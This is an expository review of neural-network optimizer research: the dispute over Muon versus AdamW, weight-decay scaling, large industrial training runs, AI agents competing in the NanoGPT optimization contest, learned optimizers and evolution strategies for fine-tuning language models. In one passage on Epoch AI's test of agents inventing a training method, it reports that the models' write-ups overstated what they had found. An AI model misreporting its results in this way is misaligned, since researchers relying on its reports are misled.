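In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues responded to an early version of the study by Wen and colleagues. They argued that the gain shrank because of how researchers choose settings for models too large to tune. They used the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues, tuned every method at 190 million weights, and scaled the settings by formula for larger models. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then kept a compute speed-up of about 1.4 times over AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights.

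The formula for the learning rate keeps each step's effect on a layer's output the same at every width. Each output is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. Adam changes each weight by a similar amount, so with twice as many inputs, a step changes the sum about twice as much. Its learning rate therefore has to be inversely proportional to the width. Muon's update has singular values of 1 whatever the size of the matrix, so for a square matrix the learning rate can stay the same.

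This difference affects weight decay. AdamW and Muon usually shrink the weights by a fraction ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. Qiu and colleagues found that this product should also be inversely proportional to the model's width. AdamW meets this condition with a fixed λ because its η already falls as width grows, but Muon's η stays the same, so researchers have to lower λ instead. Keeping λ at 0.1 for every model, as is common with AdamW, gives large Muon models too much decay.

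The effect is big enough to explain the dispute. When Qiu and colleagues scaled both of Muon's settings the way that suits AdamW, its speed-up on a model with 1.4 billion weights fell below 1.1 times. They estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, because loss falls so slowly as compute increases.

Wen and colleagues kept Muon's weight decay constant as their models grew, and re-tuned only its learning rate. Their largest model was three times as wide as their smallest, so Qiu's formula would have cut the decay to a third. I think the constant decay probably accounts for some of the decline. It may not account for all of it, because a constant value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in the smaller models.

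| Study | Weights | Tokens per batch | Tokens per weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 400,000 or more | Mostly 20 to 160 | Best speed-up falls from 1.4 to 1.1 |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 to 720 million | 16,000 to 2 million | About 5 to 270 | AdEMAMix and MARS lead at 720 million |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | 131,000 | 20 | Speed-up stays near 1.4 |

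Wen and Qiu both found that matrix methods outperform a well-tuned AdamW on the same amount of data, but by much less than a factor of two. Neither team counted the optimizer's own computation when measuring these speed-ups. Neither trained a model above 1.4 billion weights, so their results don't settle what happens at larger sizes. Qiu's runs also used only 20 tokens per weight, the Chinchilla ratio, while companies often train on far more. A better test would apply Qiu's scaling formulas at eight times that ratio and with larger batches.

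### Controlling the length of the weights

Later work supports the idea that weight decay caused part of the trouble. Many weight matrices in a language model come just before or after a layer that normalises its input, so multiplying such a matrix by a constant hardly changes the network's output. The output depends mainly on the matrix's direction, treating all its entries as one long vector.

A step of a given length turns a short vector more than a long one. A perpendicular step of 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by only 0.57 degrees. Perpendicular steps also make the vector slightly longer, so without weight decay the turning would slow over time. Weight decay shrinks the vector, so it acts as a second control on the learning rate.

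In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) removed this indirect control with a method called Hyperball, which gives every update a fixed length relative to the matrix, then rescales the matrix to its original length. At 1.2 billion weights, ordinary Muon again matched AdamW with about 10% fewer tokens, a speed-up of roughly 1.1, while Muon with Hyperball reached 1.2 to 1.3. The gain grew with longer training. With 8 billion weights and 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the team had chosen the settings for both runs by hand.

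But this may be another tuning effect. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) attributes the method's behaviour to a larger effective learning rate early in training, and reproduces it by changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule. If that holds generally, ordinary Muon with a better schedule could get the same benefit.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) also fixed the length of each matrix, but added a trainable scale for every row and column. The scales let training adjust sizes and directions at separate rates, though they don't let the network represent any new functions. With this method, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant as models became wider. In a 181-million-weight model, fixing the length lowered the loss with both Adam and Muon, and adding the scales lowered it further.

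They also trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The largest used 810 million of its 6.7 billion weights at a time. Muon with the new method reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute. This is the largest gain in any of these tuned comparisons, but it combines the benefits of Muon and the new method. The AdamW baseline is also uncertain at the larger sizes, because the team tuned it on the smallest model and scaled its settings up with a published formula. They acknowledge that they didn't check the formula for these networks.

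In November, *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) directly tested how much tuning can matter, using a change to Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both versions, the change gave a 1.52-fold saving in compute over constant decay. Tuning the learning rate and decay separately for each version reduced the saving to 1.03-fold and the gap in loss from 0.035 to 0.0026 bits per byte of text. More than 90% of the apparent gain therefore came from settings that suited constant decay badly.

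The remaining advantage was consistent across four random seeds and seemed to grow with model size. In a simpler version of the comparison, the gap after tuning rose from 0.0036 bits per byte with 1.9 million active weights to 0.0051 with 15 million. These are tiny models, and the two larger sizes had one seed each, so the growth may not continue. The experiment shows that a carefully run comparison with shared settings can overstate a gain roughly tenfold. It doesn't measure Muon's advantage over AdamW, because both versions used Muon.

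### Steps and seconds

Muon's per-token advantage over AdamW can disappear when the two are compared by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared them on two small language models and two image-classification tasks, using one GPU. For each task, they tried 23 configurations of each optimizer, then ran the best one with five random seeds. After training on the same data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs.

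For equal training time, Muon's average loss over the run was about 20% to 22% better than AdamW's on images, but AdamW's was 3% to 7% better on language. Muon's optimizer steps took up 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW's.

Much of this is due to tiny batches, since the language models processed only 4,096 tokens per step. Five iterations on a layer 384 wide add about 47% to the arithmetic needed to compute the gradient, by the earlier estimate for Muon (iterations times width, divided by tokens per batch). For a layer 4,096 wide and a batch of 25 million tokens, they would add less than 0.1%. The measured slowdown was larger than the extra arithmetic alone would suggest, and the team used a reference implementation that nobody had optimized for speed.

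Muon was also harder to tune among the configurations tested. With one configuration picked at random, the average loss over the run would have been 13.7% worse than the best for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With the best of ten random picks, both were within 1%.

Muon is also harder to use on large models, because engineers split each weight matrix across many GPUs. AdamW can update every piece separately, but Muon needs the whole matrix in one place. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two optimizers at Meta by training image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion weights on 256 GPUs, for 60,000 steps with each optimizer. They judged image quality by passing generated and real images through another network and measuring the distance between the statistics of its activations. Muon's best result was 12.9% to 19.1% better than AdamW's, with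 no sign that the advantage disappeared in larger models.

In wall-clock time, though, AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner at all four sizes. With Muon, the optimizer took up 41% to 45% of each step's time, including moving matrices between GPUs. Muon still ended with a lower loss, but AdamW finished its 60,000 steps earlier. The experiment doesn't show whether AdamW would have caught up if it had trained for as long as Muon.

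A faster version of Muon performs the full calculation only on every third step. On the other two, it just rescales each row of the momentum matrix, which needs little or no communication. This cut the time per step by 16% to 24%. The best image quality was within 0.5% of ordinary Muon's for the two smaller models and slightly better for the two larger ones. Much of Muon's extra time per step therefore seems avoidable, and a wall-clock comparison that uses an early implementation can go out of date quickly.

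### What the largest training runs show

Muon became widely known through a claim by Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. According to Qiu and colleagues, Moonshot reported a consistent twofold speed-up over AdamW for models with 400 million to 1.5 billion weights. Wen and colleagues criticise the comparison because it gave the optimizers the same values for the settings they share and relied on checkpoints from partway through training. The comparison also covered only the Chinchilla ratio. In Wen and colleagues' own tuned runs at that ratio and a similar size, Muon's speed-up was less than 1.2-fold.

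Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, using a variant of Muon called MuonClip. The "clip" is a safeguard that limits the growth of certain attention weights. Hägele and colleagues attribute this growth to the lengthening described above. DeepSeek also used Muon to train DeepSeek-V4, and Xin reports that Microsoft used it for the hidden layers of MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

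These runs show that Muon can train very large models stably and at an acceptable cost, which small experiments could not establish. The companies presumably also had internal tests that favoured Muon. But the runs don't measure its speed-up over AdamW, because that would require training the same model again with AdamW. Popularity is weak evidence that a training method is better, since AdamW was the default for years and many researchers copied GPT-3's learning rate even though a better one could have doubled their training speed.

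Wen and colleagues note that pre-training made up over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. If the optimizer added no time to each step, a 1.4x speed-up would save about 27% of such a model's total training cost, and a 1.1x speed-up about 9%.

The best large-scale evidence comes from NVIDIA, which trained AdamW models for comparison. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW when both used batches of 25 million tokens. The Muon model scored 58.2 on a hard general-knowledge test, compared with 54.5 for the AdamW model, and 82.5 on mathematics, compared with 79.7. The two models scored the same on coding.

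The team didn't tune each optimizer separately. They scaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's and used the same learning rate for both. The AdamW run was NVIDIA's existing baseline for that model, so sharing its learning rate is more likely to have hurt Muon than AdamW. The result counts against the prediction that Muon's advantage would vanish in models of several billion weights, but that prediction was based on dense models, which aren't directly comparable with a mixture-of-experts model.

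In a larger comparison, with 72 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches twice as large. It scored higher on coding (63.5 to 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 to 84.0). This comparison is harder to interpret because only the Muon run started with small batches and increased them gradually, so the optimizer may not be the only reason for the difference.

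SOAP needed changes before it worked at this scale. Its usual implementation updates its rotated axes only about every ten steps, and each update leaves out the current gradient. With large batches, this caused temporary loss spikes in a 621-million-weight model and made the training of an 8-billion-weight model diverge. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by updating the axes at every step, including the current gradient in each update, and estimating the gradient statistics more stably. The improved SOAP slightly outperformed Muon for most of a run on another 30-billion-weight model.

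Muon's clearest practical benefit was that it worked well with larger batches. AdamW's results got worse as batches grew, but the 30-billion-weight model trained by Muon with 75 million tokens per batch still did about as well on most tests as AdamW did with 25 million. With the larger batches, training on 3 trillion tokens takes 40,000 steps instead of 120,000. The Muon run took somewhat more than 40,000 because its batches started small, but a company with enough GPUs could still finish training much sooner without using more data.

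## Searching for better update rules, by competition and by machine

In 2026, entrants in a public contest trained a small language model to a fixed loss in about a quarter fewer steps than ordinary Muon needs. AI agents working on the same task without internet access found most of the gain beyond what careful tuning gives, using ideas already in the literature. The update rule can therefore be improved on for this task, but there is much less evidence that the improvements carry over to other models or to large training runs.

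### The NanoGPT optimization contest

The contest is a branch of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a target loss in the least time on eight GPUs. Keller Jordan, who invented Muon, set up both. Optimizers account for little of the speedrun's recent progress. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the gain from each record. NorMuon, a variant of Muon that also evens out the size of the update's rows, cut the time from 141.5 to 140.7 seconds. A follow-up that adjusted its learning rate and step logic saved another 1.9 seconds, more than NorMuon itself had. Upgrading PyTorch saved 4.2 seconds. In October, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds with a change outside the optimizer, giving the network hints retrieved with n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens).

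The optimization track removes that freedom. Every entrant trains the same model of 124 million weights on the same data, with 524,288 tokens per step. Entrants may change the optimizer, its settings, the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights. They try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible, however long each step takes.

*Leaderboard*, a file from a workspace for AI agents, copies the track's first three entries. The later figures come from two studies by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for them.

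| Date (2026) | Entry | Steps to loss 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| April | AdamW | 5,625 |
| April | Muon, learning rate 0.02 | 3,600 |
| April | Muon, learning rate 0.025 | 3,500 |
| May | Best human entry | 2,990 |
| May | Best AI agent | 2,930 |
| By August | Muon with tuned settings | 3,250 |
| August | Best human entry, awaiting acceptance | 2,600 |

The first gap in the table probably overstates Muon's advantage. AdamW needed 1.6 times as many steps as the better of the two April Muon entries, but Wen and colleagues found no speed-up above 1.4 for any optimizer. Their best learning rate for AdamW at a similar model size was 0.008, while the contest's AdamW entry used 0.0015. The two setups differ in other ways, but part of the gap may come from the AdamW entry's learning rate being too low.

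Tuning also explains part of the later improvement, since better settings alone took Muon from 3,500 steps to 3,250. The further reduction of 650 steps, or 20%, is a fairer measure of what new ideas added, although those entries also used tuned settings.

### AI agents as entrants

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, worked on the contest for two weeks. They completed about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

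Both agents depended heavily on other people's entries. Their best recipes both included Contra-Muon, a variant that another entrant had posted publicly. Claude Code found it only because the agent had stopped working and, when restarted, checked the repository again. In a separate phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty test, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also kept adding components and rarely removed any. When Claude Code removed the parts that were making its final recipe worse, the recipe needed about 20 fewer steps.

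Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, cut the agents off from the internet. It covers 153 runs with 18 models. Each run used eight GPUs, and some lasted more than a week. The agents started from the tuned Muon script and knew only that a better method existed. To claim a record, an agent had to train a model with its recipe eight times, on seeds it could not change, and get an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe that was not good enough would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. Under this rule, the tuned Muon baseline needed 3,290 steps instead of 3,250.

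| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising of three or more runs. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 stayed ahead when every model got the same time, the same number of experiments or the same number of output tokens.

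By Prime Intellect's count, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record of 2,600 steps. This figure may be slightly low, because the human entry did not have to pass the stricter test. If the human entry would also have needed 40 more steps under that test, as the baseline did, Fable 5 closed about 87% of the gap.

No run produced a fundamentally new method. The successful recipes used better preconditioning, limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging of the weights near the end. Almost every model came up with these ideas, so the difference between models lay in how they tested them. The weaker ones dropped an idea after one bad run, or after a crash caused by their own code. The stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas whenever the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a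 new record by retuning β₂, which it had already tuned under an earlier recipe. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each made training worse alone, and one late search of this kind saved 31 steps.

Agents had shown a similar pattern in a speed contest for image classification. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got faster mostly by shortening the training schedule, from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. Of the three agents, only Fable was able to add new ideas to the best existing solution.

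Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents can invent a training method, which is a different skill from recombining known parts. Agents had to find a technique as good as one from a recent paper that they had never seen. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a language model is given feedback on a failed attempt, and training moves the predictions it makes without the feedback towards those it makes with it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models that had prior knowledge of SDPO did better but still did not match it.

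This is weak evidence about optimizers, because SDPO changes what the network learns from and still uses an ordinary optimizer. Agents may find it easier to improve update rules, because the contest gives them a quick and precise score. But the results suggest that agents' failure to produce new methods is not specific to the NanoGPT task.

### Details that can sink a good method

The agents' published logs show how easily an optimizer can be rejected for the wrong reason. Kimi K3's first run with SOAP, which applies Adam's scaling along rotated axes, ended at a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for variants of Muon. The agent reproduced the failure on a small noisy quadratic, where SOAP still had 79% of its starting error after 400 steps, while SGD had less than 1%. SOAP's update had become almost perpendicular to the gradient.

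The fault was that the code rotated SOAP's averages of squared gradients when the axes changed. SOAP's momentum can be rotated this way, but the averages can't, because squares don't transform like the components of a vector. After Kimi K3 made the code restart the averages in the new axes, the loss fell to 3.57. That was still far behind Muon, so the agent gave up on SOAP. But Claude Code's record of 2,930 steps in May had used SOAP for some of its weight matrices, so Kimi K3's result reflects its own implementation more than the method.

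Ordinary settings can have the same effect. In the May study, Prime Intellect noticed that the agents often tried a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, which was partly why they dropped Shampoo and SOAP early. Codex also stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, even though the ranking of two methods can change near the end.

A more accurate calculation doesn't necessarily train better either. Muon's usual coefficients leave the singular values of its update anywhere between about 0.68 and 1.13 after six rounds, instead of at 1. Kimi K3 found coefficients that, in precise arithmetic, brought every value that started above 0.02 to within 0.1% of 1. The loss with these was 3.2890, compared with 3.2868 for the standard version. The gap could be noise, since the pass mark for records implies that losses vary by about 0.0013 from seed to seed, but there was no sign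 that Muon's imprecision was making training worse.

### Learned optimizers and program search

Researchers were automating the search for update rules long before agents could write code. One approach replaces the update formula with a small neural network. For each weight in the model being trained, this network receives the gradient and a few running averages and outputs the change to make. The network itself is trained through meta-training, in which researchers use it to train many other models and adjust it so that those models end with a lower loss.

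Metz, Harrison and colleagues took this furthest in *VeLO* (2022). They trained a learned optimizer on thousands of small tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning). The optimizer was meant to work on new problems without tuning, and in their own tests it often outperformed tuned versions of Adam.

VeLO did much worse in an independent test. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues ran it on the AlgoPerf tasks in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) and found that it had an important setting that needed tuning for each problem. It did not lower the training loss faster than competing methods or reliably find better solutions.

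Later work has made meta-training possible with much less compute. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) meta-trained an optimizer called Celo for 24 GPU-hours, and reported that it outperformed tuned conventional optimizers on tasks unlike those it had trained on. They ran this comparison themselves, however, and VeLO also did well in its inventors' tests.

The other approach searches for a formula that people can read. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues wrote AdamW as a short program, then made random edits and kept the versions that trained small networks best. After they simplified the winner by hand, they had Lion:

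c ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The symbols mean the same as in AdamW. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of c, so apart from the decay, every weight moves by η at each step. The step uses β₁ = 0.9, while the stored average uses β₂ = 0.99, so the average draws on many past gradients but the newest gradient still has a substantial effect on the step. Lion doesn't track squared gradients, so it stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two.

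Chen and colleagues reported that Lion trained image generators with up to 2.3 times less compute than AdamW. Wen and colleagues tested Lion and other tuned optimizers on language models, and the methods that treat each weight separately had average speed-ups below 1.2 times. Lion's speed-up apparently depends on tuning, though its memory saving doesn't. The automated search also didn't find the larger gains that people later got by treating each weight matrix as a whole.

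### An agent inside the training run

VeLO and Lion are fixed before training starts. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Optimizers*, let an AI agent change the update rule while the network trains. Their system, OPAL, starts from an ordinary recipe. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, monitors training and rewrites the optimizer's source code when it sees a reason to. It can give each group of weights its own rule, change the schedule, or respond to a sudden rise in the loss. The agent keeps nothing from earlier runs, though the underlying language model's training data presumably included a good deal about optimizers.

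Bai and colleagues designed OPAL for people who can do only one serious training run and have no recipe tuned for their problem. To test it on such problems, they slightly changed the NanoGPT contest. In three versions the model trained on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text, and in a fourth it used a quarter of the usual batch size. They compared OPAL with five recipes from the contest's leaderboard, making only natural adjustments to these for the new settings. The five included AdamW, tuned Muon and a version of the Shampoo method that the agents had dropped in May. OPAL matched or outperformed the best of them in all four versions.

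OPAL also did better than the official recipes for two image generators, as measured by the distance between generated and real images described earlier (lower is better). It improved the score from 5.15 to 4.33 for the generator whose recipe used AdamW, and from 3.39 to 3.19 for the one whose recipe used a variant of Muon. But researchers rarely tune optimizer settings for such models, so a fixed recipe with a better learning rate might have done as well.

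A direct test of this possibility used Amharic text. The score is the number of bits needed to encode a sentence from held-out text, so lower is better.

| Training method | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Official recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the official recipe | 81.11 |
| Official recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from the swept recipe | 80.73 |

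Choosing a better learning rate lowered the score by 2.59 bits, while OPAL lowered it by 2.37 bits without a learning-rate sweep. Once the learning rate was right, rewriting the update rule during training lowered the score by only another 0.16 bits. On this task, OPAL was mainly a substitute for tuning. It was useful because it needed only one training run, while a sweep needs several.

The language-model tokens that the agent uses cost money. For a model as small as the one in the contest, a few extra training runs may get the same result for less. For a very large model, the tokens would be a tiny part of the total cost and a full sweep would be impractical, so the method could be worth much more. It would also be riskier, since one bad rewrite could ruin an expensive run.

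### Whether a record carries over

The search is worthwhile only if its results are useful for training other models. Prime Intellect's agents used 14,000 GPU-hours to make a training run 16% shorter than with April's Muon, and their runs took an average of only 1.4 GPU-hours each.

The contest differs from a large training run in several ways. The 2,600-step entry processes about 1.4 billion tokens, or 11 per weight. That is little more than half the Chinchilla ratio, and the ranking of optimizers can change with more data. The fixed target also rewards tricks that matter less elsewhere. In the May recipes, for example, the learning-rate schedule was set for more steps than the model needed to reach 3.28. This helps an entrant reach the target early, whereas a company wants the lowest loss at the end of the run. The contest also counts only steps, so a record may not save any time.

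A contest with dozens of entries on one task will also favour recipes that fit the quirks of that task. The statistical rules guard against lucky seeds but not against this. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from such a speedrun will scale or be useful in real training.

But Muon is one clear precedent for success. Jordan developed it on the original NanoGPT speedrun, and companies now use it to train models with more than a trillion weights. Hyperball is a more recent test case. Versions of it were among the entries that the agents built on in May, and it increased Muon's lead over AdamW in the larger tests described earlier, though a better learning-rate schedule might have done the same. Most of the other ideas behind the 2,600-step record have not yet been tested in tuned comparisons on models with a billion weights or more.

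## Training networks without backpropagated gradients

Evolution strategies train a network by testing random changes to its weights, so they need no backward pass. Because they only estimate the gradient that backpropagation computes exactly, they need far more computation to train a network from scratch. But they can compete with gradient methods at fine-tuning language models on rewards that can't be differentiated. Other methods replace backpropagation with learning rules local to each layer, or turn training into a convex problem, but they have clearly succeeded only on small tasks.

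### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy makes N copies of a network, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and measures their losses. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that gave low losses and away from the noise that gave high ones. This improves one network step by step, whereas guess and check draws complete sets of weights at random and keeps those that fit.

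Let each εᵢ be a list of d independent standard normal numbers, one per weight, and let σ set the size of the noise. The update is

ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) Σᵢ L(w + σεᵢ)εᵢ

w ← w − ηĝ

For small σ, L(w + σε) is roughly L(w) + σ(g·ε), where g is the true gradient. Multiplying this by ε/σ and averaging over many draws removes the first term, because ε and −ε are equally likely. The second term becomes the average of (g·ε)ε, which equals g because the entries of ε are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. So ĝ is a noisy estimate of g. Implementations usually subtract the average loss from each copy's loss first, which removes much of the noise.

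For any σ, the average of ĝ is the gradient of a smoothed loss, L_σ(w) = E[L(w + σε)], which is the average loss of the perturbed copies. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) explains that this smoothed loss has a gradient even where the original loss jumps. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is 1 when w is negative and 0 otherwise. At w = −1 the slope is zero, so gradient descent never changes w. With σ = 1, the smoothed loss is the probability that w + ε is negative. Its slope at w = −1 is −0.24, so the update increases w.

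### The cost of a good estimate

How well ĝ points along the true gradient depends on the number of copies and the number of weights. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate this for a linear loss. If the average update moves a distance α along the gradient, it also moves about α√((d − 1)/N) in random directions perpendicular to it. The cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is then about

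√(N/(N + d))

With N = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000, the formula gives a cosine of 0.1. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) compared estimates with backpropagated gradients for blocks of 256 weights in a language model. With 8,192 random directions, the cosine was between 0.980 and 0.984, while the formula gives 0.985.

If the loss curves equally in every direction, the best step along an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is c lowers the loss by only c² times as much as the best step along the gradient itself. With a cosine of 0.1, that is about 1%, so matching one gradient step takes about 100 updates of 10,000 evaluations each. The total is a million evaluations, no fewer than nudging each weight separately would take, whereas backpropagation needs the equivalent of only a few.

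### Why fine-tuning can work with 30 copies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026; not the Qiu group that studied Muon) fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using only 30 copies per update, even though this calculation seems to rule out large models. For 7 billion weights, the formula gives a cosine of 0.000065, which means the update moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as along the gradient.

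Movement in an irrelevant direction does no harm if the loss is flat there. On a quadratic loss, Dailey and colleagues' analysis gives an expected improvement per update of roughly

α‖g‖ − α² tr(Q)/(2N)

where tr(Q) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The number of weights matters only through this sum. As an invented example, take ‖g‖ = 1 and α = 0.01. If 1,000 directions have curvature 1 and the rest are flat, any N above 5 makes progress. If all 7 billion directions have curvature 1, N has to exceed 35 million.

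Pretrained language models seem to be closer to the first case. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning, and that a model can learn some mathematical reasoning tasks by updating only 13 parameters. This doesn't help with pre-training, where Sarkar and colleagues found that large populations were critical.

Dailey and colleagues also found that the model can improve even when every copy does worse than the original. This happened for most of a 500-update run in which they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 copies. All the copies lose a similar amount from the curvature, because random vectors with so many entries have almost the same length, so the differences between their scores still show which directions are better. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked, but not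 as well as the weighted average. In the team's own analysis, the useful part of each update lies along the gradient, although the team calls the method a new optimization paradigm, different from gradient descent.

Even 30 copies may be more than necessary. Qiu and colleagues rescale the scores in each population to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two scores, this always gives +1 and −1, whether the original difference was large or negligible. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, turning off this rescaling kept a run with two copies from collapsing.

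### EGGROLL

Large populations are slow on GPUs because each copy has its own weights. A GPU works fastest when it loads a weight matrix once and uses it for many inputs, but ordinary evolution strategies need a different matrix for every copy. EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues introduced in November 2025, avoids this by making each perturbation of an m × n weight matrix W a product of two thin matrices:

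E = ABᵀ/√r

Here A is m × r, B is n × r, and r can be as small as 1. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer with r = 1, each copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The layer's output for input x becomes

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r)A(Bᵀx)

All copies share the computationally heavy multiplication by W, and the correction adds little work. EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of just running the model on large batches. For models with a billion weights, it is about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies.

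Each perturbation has rank r, but the update is a weighted sum of many of them, so it can change the matrix in every direction. Kaya and Hashemi show that restricting the rank reduces accuracy very little. On a linear loss, using r = 1 for a layer of width 4,096 increases the variance of the estimate by only 0.098%. On a quadratic loss, the average update is also exact. They constructed a function on which rank-one updates move away from the optimum on average, but raising the rank from one to eight did not reproducibly help in their language-model tests.

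They also test each perturbation only once and compare its score with the average of the other copies, whereas EGGROLL tests each perturbation with both signs and uses the difference. Their method roughly halves the squared error for the same number of evaluations. In equal training time, a model with 8 billion weights reached 80.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when trained with their method and 65.9% when trained with EGGROLL.

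Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch. The model was a six-layer recurrent network of width 256 that predicted text one character at a time. All its weights were 8-bit integers, and its only activation function was the clipping that happens when an integer exceeds its range. With 1,048,576 copies per update, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with the same number of sequences per step, reached 3.58.

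This result is impressive as a demonstration, but it isn't evidence that evolution strategies train networks better. The largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, the architectures differed, and the baseline used plain SGD. Both losses are also high, close to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates for predicting each letter of English from the previous one.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

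Fine-tuning on a reward is a fairer comparison, because the gradient method also has to use noisy estimates. The reward might be 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Backpropagation can't differentiate such a reward, so the usual solution is reinforcement learning. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several answers to each question, then uses backpropagation to make the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Evolution strategies add random noise to the weights instead of relying on randomness in the choice of words.

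Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The team used the same evolution-strategy settings for all seven models but searched a small grid of settings for each reinforcement-learning run. Evolution strategies did better on every model, and raised the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement-learning method reached 57.5%.

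The advantage of evolution strategies was less clear on mathematics. Three checkpoints trained with them on a standard dataset scored 76.6% to 80.6% on a 500-problem test, while three published models trained by reinforcement learning scored 78.0% to 80.6%.

In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on two small models in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies and a different implementation of GRPO. They trained on 200 examples per task, with the same batch size and number of sampled answers for both methods. GRPO did better in seven of eight cases, usually by three or four percentage points. The table compares the two teams' Countdown accuracies.

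| Model | Evolution strategies (Qiu) | Best reinforcement learning (Qiu) | Evolution strategies (Abdi) | GRPO (Abdi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 31.0% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, both teams got similar results from evolution strategies, but with reinforcement learning, Abdi and colleagues got more than twice the accuracy that Qiu and colleagues did. The most likely explanation is that Qiu and colleagues' baseline was weak for this model, although the two teams' evaluations may also have differed.

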